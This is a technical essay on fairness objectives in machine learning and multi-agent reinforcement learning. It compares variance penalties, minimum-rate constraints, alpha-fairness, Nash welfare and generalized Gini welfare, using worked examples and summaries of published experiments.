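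The first result is that some reductions in ε make the classifier worse at its task without changing anyone's classification. This is worse for the organisation that uses the classifier and makes no difference to either group. The second result is that, at some values of ε where classifications do change, a stricter requirement takes a favourable classification from one person and gives none to anyone else. Always preferring the classifier with the smaller ε therefore violates the Pareto principle.

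Hu and Chen also tested the method on census data, treating a prediction of income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. The requirement began to affect the classifier once ε fell below about 0.175. Tightening it further generally raised women's welfare and lowered men's, but over some ranges of ε both fell. Hu and Chen suggest that someone who puts welfare first might prefer an ε of about 0.045 to one of about 0.015.

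The figures in the second result and the census curves are approximate because the calculation treats people inside the margin as misclassified, although some of them are on the correct side of the boundary. The proof by Yang and colleagues does not use this approximation, and it confirms that stricter parity can lower both groups' rates.

### Choosing only among efficient models

Penalties can also produce inefficient models. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained classifiers on three samples of American employment data with a fairness penalty of varying strength, and measured the average prediction error, or loss, for men and for women. As the penalty grew, the models moved well away from the Pareto front, meaning that some other model would have had a lower loss for one sex and no higher loss for the other.

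Their alternative, BADR, separates efficiency from fairness. An inner step trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses, and an outer step adjusts the weights to improve whatever fairness measure the designer chooses. If every weight is positive, the trained model must be efficient, because any model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a lower weighted sum. The designer can then use a gap or a variance as the fairness measure without selecting an inefficient model.

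Tanji and colleagues report that BADR did better on the chosen measure than other efficient methods, including one that minimises the loss of the worst-off group, without reducing accuracy. The guarantee of efficiency depends on strongly convex losses, which simple models such as regularised logistic regression have and deep neural networks generally lack. The outer step may also stop at weights that small adjustments cannot improve, even if better weights exist elsewhere.

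For the agent that a salesperson and an accountant share, this approach would discard R = (1, 1) as inefficient and then choose Q = (5, 3) over P = (9, 1), because Q has the smaller gap. But it doesn't limit how much one person can lose for each unit the other gains. It would choose a policy offering (3.1, 3.1) over Q, because that policy is also efficient and has no gap. The salesperson would then lose 1.9 units for the accountant to gain 0.1, a ratio of nineteen to one. Restricting the choice to efficient policies prevents levelling down, but the gap measure still determines how strongly the method favours the worse off.

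### Agents that learned to share a job

For reinforcement learning, the most useful evidence comes from DECAF, the resource-sharing system in which Kumar and Yeoh subtract variance from total utility. They tested it on five simulated tasks. In one task, Job, four workers start in the corners of a seven-by-seven grid with a single job at the centre. A worker earns one unit for each step on the job's square, and only one worker can stand there at a time. A run lasts 100 steps, so a fair result requires workers to leave the square while they could still earn more.

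Kumar and Yeoh compared three ways of learning the same objective. The joint method learns one estimate of utility and fairness combined. The split method learns two separate estimates and combines them when making a decision. The fair-only method takes an existing, fixed estimate of utility and learns only the fairness part. They also adapted two older methods, FEN and SOTO. In FEN, each participant learns when to act greedily and when to act fairly. SOTO maximises a welfare function, and they trained one version on alpha-fairness and another on generalized Gini welfare.

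For each of their own methods, Kumar and Yeoh selected the fairness weight β that gave the highest value of 0.1 times the total minus 0.9 times the variance. The last column below applies that selection score to every method's average results in the Job task:

| Method | Total | Minimum | Variance | Generalized Gini welfare | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 88.63 | 18.13 | 13.38 | 37.88 | −3.18 |
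| Joint | 88.43 | 16.99 | 25.14 | 37.12 | −13.78 |
| Fair-only | 61.68 | 13.13 | 4.59 | 26.65 | 2.04 |
| SOTO, alpha-fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SOTO, generalized Gini | 80.57 | 4.9 | 242.3 | 22.17 | −210.01 |
| FEN | 94.88 | 0 | 1683.49 | 11.87 | −1505.65 |

Fair-only had the lowest variance of the first three methods, but its average worker earned 15.42 units, less than the roughly 18 units the worst-off worker earned under the split method. In the alpha-fairness version of SOTO, no worker earned anything, so the variance was zero, which is perfectly fair by that measure. This version also has a better selection score than the split method.

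This is because the selection score weighted inequality much more heavily than the training objective did. With four workers, a gain lowers the selection score if the person who gains is already more than 0.22 units above the mean. In training, β was 0.2 for all three of Kumar and Yeoh's methods in this task, so a gain lowered the objective only for someone more than 8 units above the mean. A lead of 8 would make the variance at least 21.3, and the split method's variance averaged 13.38. Its workers therefore probably stayed within the range where the training objective rewarded every gain. A penalty that fails the monotonicity test can still train a system well if its weight is low enough for the outcomes the system reaches.

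The table cannot show that penalising variance caused the losses under the fair-only method, since the split method trained on the same objective with the same weight. Kumar and Yeoh instead attribute the losses to the fair-only method's utility estimate, which comes from a system trained without regard to fairness. As fairness changes the system's behaviour, the system encounters situations where the old estimate is inaccurate.

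The collapse of SOTO is not evidence against alpha-fairness either. The outcome's alpha-fairness score was −55.21, the lowest of any method in this task, so training failed to maximise the objective. Part of the difficulty came from the small penalty for being far from the job, which the Job task uses to guide learners. SOTO applies its welfare function to all the rewards together, including this penalty, so Kumar and Yeoh had to make the penalty very weak.

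### Learning to do nothing

The variance penalty's clearest problem appeared in DECAF's training procedure. Everyone starts a run with zero, and Kumar and Yeoh observe that "the zero vector is perfectly fair". The first reward anyone earns creates inequality, and they found that systems could respond to the penalty by learning to avoid useful actions.

The size of the weight matters here too. If one of four workers earns a unit while the rest have nothing, the total rises by 1 and the variance by 0.1875. The score still rises when β is 0.2, but it falls when β is above about 0.84, and a learner that looks only one step ahead would then leave the job empty. A learner that plans further ahead might accept the temporary inequality to give the other workers a turn later.

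As a remedy, Kumar and Yeoh credited everyone with a small, slightly random amount at the start, which they call a warm start. They also made older rewards count for less over time. Both changes helped training considerably, especially with variance. The changes affect the starting point and the size of the leads, but not the formula.

### Variance against welfare functions

DECAF also reports results that favour penalties. Kumar and Yeoh scored their three variance-trained methods on alpha-fairness and generalized Gini welfare, the measures that the two versions of SOTO had trained on. In four of the five tasks, all three methods beat the alpha-fairness version of SOTO on alpha-fairness and the Gini version on generalized Gini welfare. In the fifth task, all the scores were close.

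One of the larger differences was in a task where five participants collect materials to build things. The variance-trained methods scored between 33.45 and 35.67 on generalized Gini welfare, while the version of SOTO trained on that measure scored 10.89. Variance was evidently a usable training signal, but the comparison between objectives was not fair, because SOTO was designed for participants who act independently, while DECAF's central controller finds the best allocation for the whole group. Kumar and Yeoh had to let SOTO's participants choose one after another in random order, which can waste opportunities. They gave SOTO five times as many training steps, but this could not make up for the lack of coordination.

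The appendix to the DECAF paper comes closer to a better comparison, which would keep the learning method fixed and change only the objective. Kumar and Yeoh trained their own three methods on alpha-fairness with alpha equal to 1, on generalized Gini welfare, and on the minimum. These systems also offered a good range of trade-offs between total utility and fairness, and they often beat SOTO and FEN on both. In the building task, the system that simply maximised total utility was already almost the fairest by alpha-fairness and generalized Gini welfare, so there was little room to improve fairness by those measures.

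The results were weaker in the Job task and in a simplified version of it. SOTO was competitive there, especially on alpha-fairness, and some DECAF systems did less well. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that this may be due to how they divided the fairness reward. For variance, each participant's reward reflected that participant's own distance from the mean. For alpha-fairness and generalized Gini welfare, everyone received an equal share of the change in the group's score, so the reward was less informative about whose action helped. The experiments therefore don't show whether variance or a Pareto-monotone welfare function trains better agents when the rewards are equally informative.

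### The practical case for penalties

A penalty gives the operator a separate control for fairness. The split method estimates utility and fairness separately, so an operator can change β after training instead of training a new model for each setting, and can see how much each part contributed to a decision. In a task where collecting resources makes participants faster and so able to collect more, three trained models were enough to reproduce nearly the full range of trade-offs between utility and fairness.

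Penalties can also produce fair results with only a modest loss of total utility. In the simplified version of the Job task, the fair-only method achieved a total of 96, and its worst-off worker earned 22.71, compared with 24 under a perfectly equal division. FEN's total was higher, at 99.89, but its worst-off worker earned nothing. Kumar and Yeoh also found that as they raised β, variance began to fall before total utility did, so some reductions in inequality lowered total utility very little.

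These advantages don't depend on penalising inequality. In the appendix experiments, Kumar and Yeoh replaced variance with alpha-fairness, generalized Gini welfare or the minimum, and kept the adjustable β. If the objective is (1 − β) times the total plus β times one of these functions, it is Pareto-monotone for any β below 1, provided alpha-fairness is used only with positive returns. This is because the total rises whenever one agent gains and no other loses, and none of these functions falls. A designer can therefore have the same control without a formula that might reward harm.

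Another argument for penalties is that inequality has effects the measured returns leave out. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss philosophers who hold that large inequalities damage relations between citizens, for example by encouraging servility among the worse off and arrogance among the better off. If an agent measures only qualified leads and reconciled accounts, a gap between the salesperson and the accountant could cause resentment that neither return includes, and a penalty could stand in for that harm. This argument assumes that a smaller gap benefits someone, whereas some philosophers consider equality good in itself.

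Levelling down can be a deliberate step towards a better arrangement. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that members of the gay and lesbian community saw this as support for extending marriage to same-sex couples. They also discuss college sport, where raising every programme to the funding of the most favoured men's teams might be unaffordable. Some of the money would then have to come from those teams, although this is redistribution rather than levelling down if other programmes receive it.

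Levelling down can also do social harm. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither could use a public pool, but the city had expressed contempt for the people who had sought entry. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of better social relations, and a designer who justifies levelling down by its social benefits needs to show who benefits and by how much. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, researchers in fair machine learning don't collect the evidence that would justify it. They argue that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because it measures gaps between groups but not how well each group fares.

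They consider levelling down especially hard to defend when one person's share takes nothing from another's. Finding cancer in one patient does not by itself stop a doctor from finding it in another. The shared agent's time is different, because an hour spent on sales leads is an hour not spent on the accounts. Helping the accountant can justify taking time from the salesperson, but it cannot justify leaving the agent idle, as R does.

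### A minimum for everyone

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with minimum-rate constraints. The designer sets a minimum for an important rate, such as 85 percent recall, that the system must reach in every group. Developers can then look for the most accurate classifier that meets this requirement. A group already above the minimum can stay there, since lowering its recall would not help the system meet the requirement. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that such constraints can improve results for disadvantaged groups without making them worse for others.

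Raising one group's recall without lowering any other group's reduces overall accuracy more than parity does, because it requires changing the classification of people about whom the system is more confident. A minimum recall also needs a limit on false alarms, because a test can catch every cancer by labelling every patient "high risk". If a clinic can scan only a fixed number of people, flagging more patients in one group may leave fewer scans for the other.

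The same idea works for agents. Suppose the shared agent must give each user a return of at least 3 and otherwise maximise the total. P and R fail the requirement, so the agent chooses Q. Unlike a cap on the gap, a minimum never rules out a policy because someone gains. The objective is Pareto-monotone among policies that meet the requirement, because every gain raises the total.

If no policy meets the minimum, the designer needs a further rule. With a minimum of 4, all three policies fail, and an agent that treated every failure alike could choose R. A minimum also gives extreme priority to people just below it and none to people above it. To raise the accountant from 2.9 to 3, the agent would sacrifice any amount of the salesperson's return above 3. Once both users have at least 3, it would choose (20, 3) over (10, 10) because the total is higher.

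## Choosing a concave transform: priority, Nash welfare and alpha-fairness

A concave transform avoids the abrupt cut-off of a required minimum by spreading priority for the worse off over the whole range of returns. Because its curve flattens but never stops rising, a further unit counts for less the more a person already has, but it always counts for something. The curves that engineers use most often belong to one family, alpha-fairness:

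$$W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_\alpha(u_i), \qquad U_\alpha(u)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \neq 1\\[6pt] \ln u & \text{if } \alpha = 1\end{cases}$$

Here $u_i$ is person i's return, which must be positive, and α ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective favours the worse off. At α = 0, the objective is the sum of the returns.

The curve's slope at a return of u is $u^{-\alpha}$, including at α = 1, where the curve is ln u and its slope is 1/u. The slope is the weight on a person's next small gain. It is positive at every positive return, so raising one person's return without lowering anyone else's raises the score. Every member of the family is therefore Pareto-monotone for any number of people. When α is above zero, the slope falls as u rises, so the objective also satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle.

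### Scoring the three policies

| α | Score of P = (9, 1) | Score of Q = (5, 3) | Score of R = (1, 1) | Equivalent of P | Equivalent of Q | Equivalent of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.94 | 4 | 4 | 3.94 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.71 | 0 | 3 | 3.87 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.11 | −0.53 | −2 | 1.8 | 3.75 | 1 |

P ranks first at α = 0 and 0.5. Q overtakes it at about α = 0.53 and ranks first at 1 and 2. R ranks last in every row, and no larger α would put it first, because P gives the accountant the same amount as R does and the salesperson more.

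Scores in different rows have different units, so only comparisons within a row mean anything. The three columns on the right avoid this problem. They give the level e from the decomposition theorem, the return that would be just as good if everybody had it. Economists call it the equally distributed equivalent, and for this family it is

$$e = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

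This is a power mean: it raises each return to a power, averages the results and then undoes the power. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, at α = 1 the formula's limit is the geometric mean, and at α = 2 it is the harmonic mean. As α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest return. At α = 1, P scores the same as an equal split of 3 units each, even though P's total of 10 units is 4 higher. P's equivalent keeps falling towards 1 as α rises, so its lead over R shrinks but disappears only in the limit.

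The slopes also give the exchange rate for small trades, the ratio of the two returns raised to the power α. At P the rate is 3 when α is 0.5, 9 when it is 1 and 81 when it is 2. Moving from P to Q takes two units from the salesperson for each unit the accountant gains. Although the rate at P is higher than two even with α = 0.5, that setting favours P over Q because the rate falls as the gap closes, to only about 1.3 at Q. If the agent could divide its time between the two policies, α = 0.5 would lead it partway from P to Q, to returns of (7.33, 1.83). There the salesperson has four times as much as the accountant, and the rate is exactly two. With α = 1 the agent would go further, to (5.5, 2.75).

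### Where the formula came from

The logarithmic case, α = 1, goes back to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Nash's solution picks the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains, each measured from what that party would have without a deal. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so α = 1 gives the same ranking, now called Nash welfare. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura published a version for whole societies in 1979, and Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues trained groups of agents on Nash welfare in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (2026).

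Nash welfare is the only member of the family whose ranking never changes when one person's returns are multiplied by a constant. The products for P and Q are 9 and 15, and multiplying the salesperson's returns by ten raises them to 90 and 150, so Q still ranks first. But with α = 2, dividing the salesperson's returns by ten makes P rank above Q.

Anthony Atkinson reached the wider family in 1970 while looking for a better way to measure income inequality. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, he began with explicit value judgements, expressed in a welfare function, and then measured inequality as the proportion by which the equally distributed equivalent falls below the average income. For P, this index is 0.2 at α = 0.5, 0.4 at α = 1 and 0.64 at α = 2, so we can't state how unequal P is without first deciding how much priority to give the worse off. Multiplying the average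 by one minus the index gives the equally distributed equivalent, so this is another inequality adjustment that never rewards harm. According to Aaberge et al. (2017), Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969, and Atkinson learned of them only after the journal had accepted his 1970 article.

Network engineers arrived at the same curves while working out how fast each computer should send data when many share the same links. In a common scheme, each computer steadily raises its sending rate and cuts it by a fixed proportion when the network is congested. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed generalisations of this scheme to large networks and proved that they settle around a proportionally fair optimum. Rates are proportionally fair if, for any feasible alternative, the percentage gains and losses add up to zero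 or less.

The returns (5.5, 2.75) are proportionally fair if the shared agent can divide its time between P and Q. Switching entirely to P would raise the salesperson's return by 64 percent and lower the accountant's by 64 percent. Q alone is not proportionally fair, because switching from Q to P would raise the salesperson's return by 80 percent and lower the accountant's by only 67 percent. If the agent can choose only P, Q or R, none of them is proportionally fair, although Q still has the highest product of returns. A proportionally fair list of returns always maximises the sum of logarithms, but a list that maximises the sum is guaranteed to be proportionally fair only if the agent can mix the options.

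Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand generalised the criterion in 2000 by dividing each person's change in rate by their current rate raised to the power α, and showed that the result approaches the highest possible minimum rate as α grows. Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control* lists α = 2 as harmonic-mean fairness and matches the logarithm to TCP Vegas, which computers use to set how fast they send data over the internet.

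An example from *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) shows how the choice of α affects an allocation. Two jobs compete for one machine, and one of them earns more per hour. Maximising the sum gives that job the machine all the time. Proportional fairness gives both jobs equal time. Maximising the minimum gives the higher-earning job less time, so that the two earn the same. If one job earns twice as much per hour, its share of the time is two thirds at α = 0.5, half at α = 1 and 41 percent at α = 2. In problems of this kind, whoever benefits more from the time gets more of it when α is below 1 and less when α is above 1.

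### Why a sum of curves

A designer could express priority for the worse off in many other ways, so the choice of a sum needs a defence. The best one is the theorem, mentioned earlier, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It concerns rankings that are complete and consistent, and that meet the three welfarist conditions: the strong Pareto principle, anonymity, and Pareto indifference, which counts two outcomes as equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. The plain sum, generalized Gini welfare and leximin all meet these. But if a ranking also meets Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity, it must be prioritarian, with a score of the form

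$$g(u_1) + g(u_2) + \cdots + g(u_n)$$

for some strictly increasing and strictly concave curve g.

Separability and continuity make welfare a sum of functions, one for each person's return. Separability means that the lawyer's return never affects the ranking of options that differ only in the salesperson's and accountant's returns. Anonymity makes the function the same for everyone, strong Pareto makes it increasing, and Pigou-Dalton makes it strictly concave. Dropping Pigou-Dalton allows the plain sum, dropping separability allows generalized Gini welfare, and dropping continuity allows leximin. The theorem needs at least three people. With only two, separability adds nothing, because strong Pareto already ranks any options that differ in only one person's return.

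The theorem does not fix the shape of the curve. For example, $1 - e^{-u}$ rises and flattens but is not in the alpha family. It ranks Q above P, but would rank P above Q if every return were a tenth as large. With the alpha family, multiplying everyone's return by the same positive number k multiplies every score by $k^{1-\alpha}$, or adds the same constant to each when α is 1, so the ranking stays the same. Among the curves the theorem allows, only this family has that property. A designer can therefore rescale all the rewards in training without changing the ranking, which is not true of a variance penalty.

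### Why the same benefit might matter more

Utilitarians accept most of the theorem's conditions but reject Pigou-Dalton. Derek Parfit's case for it rests on separating the size of a benefit from its moral weight. He suggested that just as money has diminishing marginal utility, well-being itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance". This fits many people's judgements about cases such as Nagel's children, but it has little force for anyone who doesn't share those judgements.

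In Matthew Adler's more structured argument, each person has a claim in favour of whichever of two outcomes leaves them better off, and no claim if the two are equally good for them. When two people's claims conflict, the stronger one should prevail. A claim's strength may depend on how much the person stands to gain, how well off they are, or both. Suppose the choice is between (9, 1) and (7, 3). Each user has 2 units at stake, so if how well off they are counts at all, the worse-off user has the stronger claim. The choice should therefore be (7, 3), as Pigou-Dalton requires.

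Between P and Q, the salesperson has more at stake, 4 units against the accountant's 2, so the choice depends on how much extra weight the accountant gets for being worse off. Under the alpha-fair curves, the two claims are nearly equal at α = 0.5, with 1.53 for the salesperson and 1.46 for the accountant. At α = 1 the accountant's claim is stronger, at 1.10 against 0.59. Between P and R, only the salesperson has a claim, and it favours P, because R lowers the salesperson's return and raises nobody's. Adler also uses claims to defend separability. How the lawyer fares may affect the accountant's well-being, but the accountant's return already includes that effect, and it is hard to see why it should also change the strength of the accountant's claim.

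Utilitarians can accept the framework of claims but deny that a person's level affects the strength of their claim. Their rival principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Difference Comparison, applies to any conflict between two people when nobody else is affected. The better outcome is the one favoured by the person with more to gain or lose, and if both have the same amount at stake, the outcomes are equally good. By this principle P is better than Q, and (9, 1) and (7, 3) are equally good. Any welfarist ranking that obeys it must be utilitarian, so the disagreement is over whether a person's level gives extra weight to a benefit of a given size.

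A utilitarian may suspect that people who say yes are still thinking of resources, because it takes effort to imagine units of well-being instead. This possibility is a good reason to be cautious about a very high α, though it doesn't show that α should be zero.

The philosopher John Broome has also questioned whether prioritarianism really differs from utilitarianism. If a prioritarian sums the square roots of well-being, a critic can call the square roots "well-being", which makes the prioritarian a utilitarian. Prioritarians answer that a measure of well-being needs independent support and shouldn't be adjusted to fit a moral ranking. Designers face a practical version of this problem. Suppose the accountant's reward is already the square root of the number of reconciled entries, because later entries matter less to the accountant. The square root then describes how much good the entries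 do, and applying a logarithm to the return adds moral priority, as intended. But if the designer chose the square root to be fair, the logarithm gives priority to the worse off a second time.

### How the slope enters training

An agent that maximises the sum can add up everyone's rewards at each step and learn as if it served a single person. Ju and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with a curved objective. Standard methods depend on the Bellman equation, which splits a total into the current reward and the value of later rewards, and the logarithm of a total can't be split this way. Applying the curve to each reward separately would change the objective. If one person receives rewards of 1 and then 9, the return is the same as for 5 and then 5, but the sum of the logarithms is lower, so an agent trained on that sum would also try to spread each person's rewards evenly over time.

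For small problems, Ju and colleagues instead choose how often the agent takes each action in each state. Every person's return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so maximising a concave function of the returns is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. For larger problems they differentiate the objective. By the chain rule, the direction in which to adjust the policy is

$$\nabla W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{-\alpha}\, \nabla u_i$$

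Each update weights the gradient of a person's expected return by the slope of the concave transform at that person's current expected return. Because the weights depend on expected returns rather than realized ones, the objective is ex ante.

In practice, many training methods use advantages. The advantage of an action for a person is how much better that person can expect to do after the action than under the policy's average behaviour. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the advantages into one number:

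$$A_F = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{A_j}{(\nu + V_j)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $V_j$ is person j's expected return at the start of a run, and ν is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the shared agent currently follows P, and in some state it is equally likely to spend the next hour on leads or on accounts. Compared with its average behaviour, an hour on accounts costs the salesperson 0.4 and gives the accountant 0.2. An hour on leads does the opposite. With α = 1 and ν close enough to zero to ignore, the combined advantage of the accounts is

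$$\frac{-0.4}{9} + \frac{0.2}{1} = 0.156$$

and that of the leads is −0.156. Let one adjustable parameter, θ, be the log-odds of choosing the accounts. It starts at 0, which means even odds. Raising θ slightly raises the log-probability of the accounts at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the leads at the same rate. The gradient multiplies each combined advantage by its rate and averages over the two choices, which gives 0.5 × (0.156 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.156 × −0.5) = 0.078. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.078 and the probability of choosing the accounts rises from 50 to 51.9 percent.

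| α | Weight on salesperson | Weight on accountant | Combined advantage of the accounts | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.200 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.067 | 50.8% |
| 1 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.156 | 51.9% |
| 2 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.195 | 52.4% |

The weights change as the agent learns. If it reached Q, the same hour on the accounts would have a combined advantage of −0.4/5 + 0.2/3 = −0.013 at α = 1, and the next update would favour leads. The two terms cancel at (5.5, 2.75), the proportionally fair point.

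Suppose the agent could idle for an hour, with an advantage of −0.4 for the salesperson and 0 for the accountant. The combined advantage is negative for every α, so on average the update discourages idling. But the signal weakens from −0.4 at α = 0 to −0.044 at α = 1 and −0.005 at α = 2. At α = 2, overestimating the accountant's advantage by 0.005 would cancel it. The objective never rewards levelling down, but with strong priority it may only weakly discourage a noisy learner from doing so.

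People with very low returns cause the opposite problem, because their weights become very large. The performance guarantee that Ju and colleagues prove for their learning algorithm contains a factor of $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on everyone's return. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 10 at $\alpha = 1$ and 100 at $\alpha = 2$, so the guarantee gets much looser as priority increases.

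### Experiments with groups of agents

Both of the 2026 papers by Xu and colleagues tested these objectives in social dilemmas, games in which everyone does badly if each player pursues only its own reward. The affected parties were the simulated agents, each with its own return. This setting differs from one agent serving several users, although the welfare functions are the same.

The paper on altruism begins with two-player games. Suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. If each player adds a fraction of the other's payoff to its own, mutual cooperation becomes stable once that fraction reaches one third. If the players use the logarithms of both payoffs instead, as Xu and colleagues propose, a fraction of about 0.16 is enough. The threshold is lower because, on a logarithmic scale, the defector's gain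 from 4 to 5 is much smaller than the victim's loss from 4 to 1.

They then trained seven agents in CleanUp, a game in which agents earn a reward for each apple they harvest. Apples stop growing if the nearby river gets too dirty, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it. Each agent had its own neural networks, and a run lasted 100 steps. One group maximised the sum of all returns, and the other maximised the sum of the logarithms of those returns. Both used MAPPO, adapted to their objective.

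By the end of training, the agents that maximised the logarithms harvested about 120 apples per run, spread fairly evenly, while those that maximised the sum harvested about 40. In the second group, only two agents learned to harvest, and the others cleaned the river or did nothing. That group's Gini index was close to 0.8.

Agents trained on the sum harvested fewer apples because training failed, not because the sum is a worse objective for producing apples. The best policy for the sum must, by definition, harvest at least as many apples as any other, yet these agents harvested 40 when 120 was possible. Xu and colleagues blame the learning signal. When every agent receives everyone's rewards, an agent's signal depends heavily on events it didn't cause, and the group can get stuck in fixed roles. Dividing each agent's advantage by its expected return reduces that noise. Further tests, which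 varied how much weight agents gave to the logarithms of others' returns relative to their own, support this explanation. A weight of 0.7 produced the most apples. Full weight produced the fewest and the least equal distribution, even though it was the only setting in which all agents maximised Nash welfare itself.

Some agents may have lost out under the fairer objective. Two harvesters sharing 40 apples average 20 each, whereas seven agents sharing 120 average about 17. An even split between the two harvesters would give a Gini index of about 0.71, so an index near 0.8 suggests a split closer to 32 and 8. In that case, one agent would have lost roughly half its apples and the other six would have gained. These are rough estimates from rounded totals, but such a loss would be redistribution rather than levelling down. The game also made fairness easy to achieve because, as Xu and colleagues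 acknowledge, seven agents were too few to make apples really scarce.

Xu and colleagues' paper on heterogeneous agents, which each learn their own policy, covers the wider alpha-fair family. It adapts two existing methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, which update the agents one at a time so that each update accounts for the earlier ones. They prove that, in an idealised version of the procedure, the alpha-fair score never falls from one round to the next and the group approaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can raise the score by changing its policy alone. Individual agents can still lose along the way, because the proof concerns the group's score. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. If the river needed two cleaners at once, a group in which nobody cleaned could be stuck, because one agent cleaning alone would not help.

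They tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in CleanUp and Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents have to leave some unpicked. The baselines were the original HATRPO and HAPPO, trained on the sum, and the MAPPO version of proportional fairness from the altruism paper. Each run lasted 500 steps.

| | Harvest | CleanUp |
|---|---|---|
| Total apples, compared with training on the sum | Slightly higher | Very small advantage |
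| Effect of a higher α on equality | More equal, except for HAPPO at 1.5 | More equal |
| Compared with the MAPPO version | HATRPO about level on both measures; HAPPO more equal but with fewer apples | MAPPO version better |
| Training problems | HAPPO hard to tune at 1.5 | Sharp drops in total apples for HAPPO at 1.5 |

With these stronger baselines, the threefold difference in total apples disappeared, which is consistent with the sum's poor result in the altruism paper having come from the training method. The alpha-fair agents still shared apples more equally, with no apparent reduction in the total. In Harvest, every method learned to keep apples growing until the end of the run. All except ordinary HAPPO and its alpha-fair version at 0.5 also nearly stopped using an action that sends a rival to a random place on the map.

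Xu and colleagues report totals and Gini indexes but no returns for individual agents, so it is unclear whether any agent did worse under the alpha-fair objectives than under the sum. The Gini index could fall and the total rise slightly even if a few agents who had been far ahead lost a lot.

Performance fell noticeably once α was above 1. The weights on successful agents shrank towards zero, so learning depended mostly on the worst performers. If one of them failed to explore or got stuck, the group's updates became erratic. The constant ν, set at 0.1, caps the weights, but the cap rises with α, from about 3 at α = 0.5 to 10 at α = 1 and 32 at α = 1.5. Xu and colleagues found that smaller policy updates partly solved the problem.

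## Weighting people by rank instead of by level

Generalized Gini welfare, the weighted sum of sorted returns, gives priority to the worse off by rank, with one fixed weight for each place in the order:

$$W = w_1u_{(1)} + w_2u_{(2)} + \cdots + w_nu_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \cdots > w_n > 0$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest return and $u_{(n)}$ the highest. The economist John Weymark set out the formula's axioms in 1981. With weights of 0.7 on the lower return and 0.3 on the higher, Q = (5, 3) scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, P = (9, 1) scores 3.4 and R = (1, 1) scores 1. The score here equals the mean return minus 0.2 times the gap between the two returns.

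Equal weights turn the formula into an average. At the other extreme, if each weight is vastly larger than the next, the ranking approaches leximin.

### Why the weights must be positive and decreasing

A gain can move someone to a higher rank, which has a smaller weight, so it isn't obvious that the score always rises. A second way of writing the formula, which Siddique and colleagues used in 2020, shows that it does. Under P, the weights can be assigned in two ways. Giving 0.7 to the accountant and 0.3 to the salesperson makes a total of 3.4, and the reverse makes 6.6. The welfare score is the lower total, because putting the largest weight on the lowest return always gives the smallest sum.

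If one person gets an extra unit, every possible total rises by at least $w_n$, because that person's weight is at least $w_n$ under any assignment of the weights. The smallest total therefore also rises by at least $w_n$, so the objective is Pareto-monotone for any number of people. If $w_n$ were zero, it would be only weakly monotone.

The Pigou-Dalton principle holds because the weights decrease. Moving 2 units from the salesperson to the accountant under P raises the score by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. If a transfer moves someone past a third person, it can be split into smaller transfers that don't change the order, and in each of these the recipient has the larger weight. A transfer of 7 units, which turns (9, 1) into (2, 8), changes the score by the same amount as a transfer of 1, which gives (8, 2), because the score doesn't depend on who has which amount.

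### A fixed exchange rate

As long as the salesperson is ahead, the objective will take up to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, units from the salesperson to give the accountant one. Moving from P to Q costs two units for each unit gained, so Q wins narrowly. Moving Nagel's family to the city costs five, so the suburb wins by 13.8 to 13. The rate never changes with the distance between the two people, whereas under an alpha-fair curve it grows with the ratio of their returns:

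| Returns | Gini weights 0.7 and 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (900, 1) | 2.33 | 900 | 810,000 |
| (9, 1) | 2.33 | 9 | 81 |
| (5, 3) | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| (5.01, 5) | 2.33 | 1.002 | 1.004 |

The Gini weights give awkward results at both ends of the table. They rule out taking three units from someone at 900 to give one to someone at 1, which most prioritarians would think well worth doing. Yet they allow a small transfer that takes more than two units from someone at 5.01 for each unit it gives to someone at 5, even though the two are almost equally well off.

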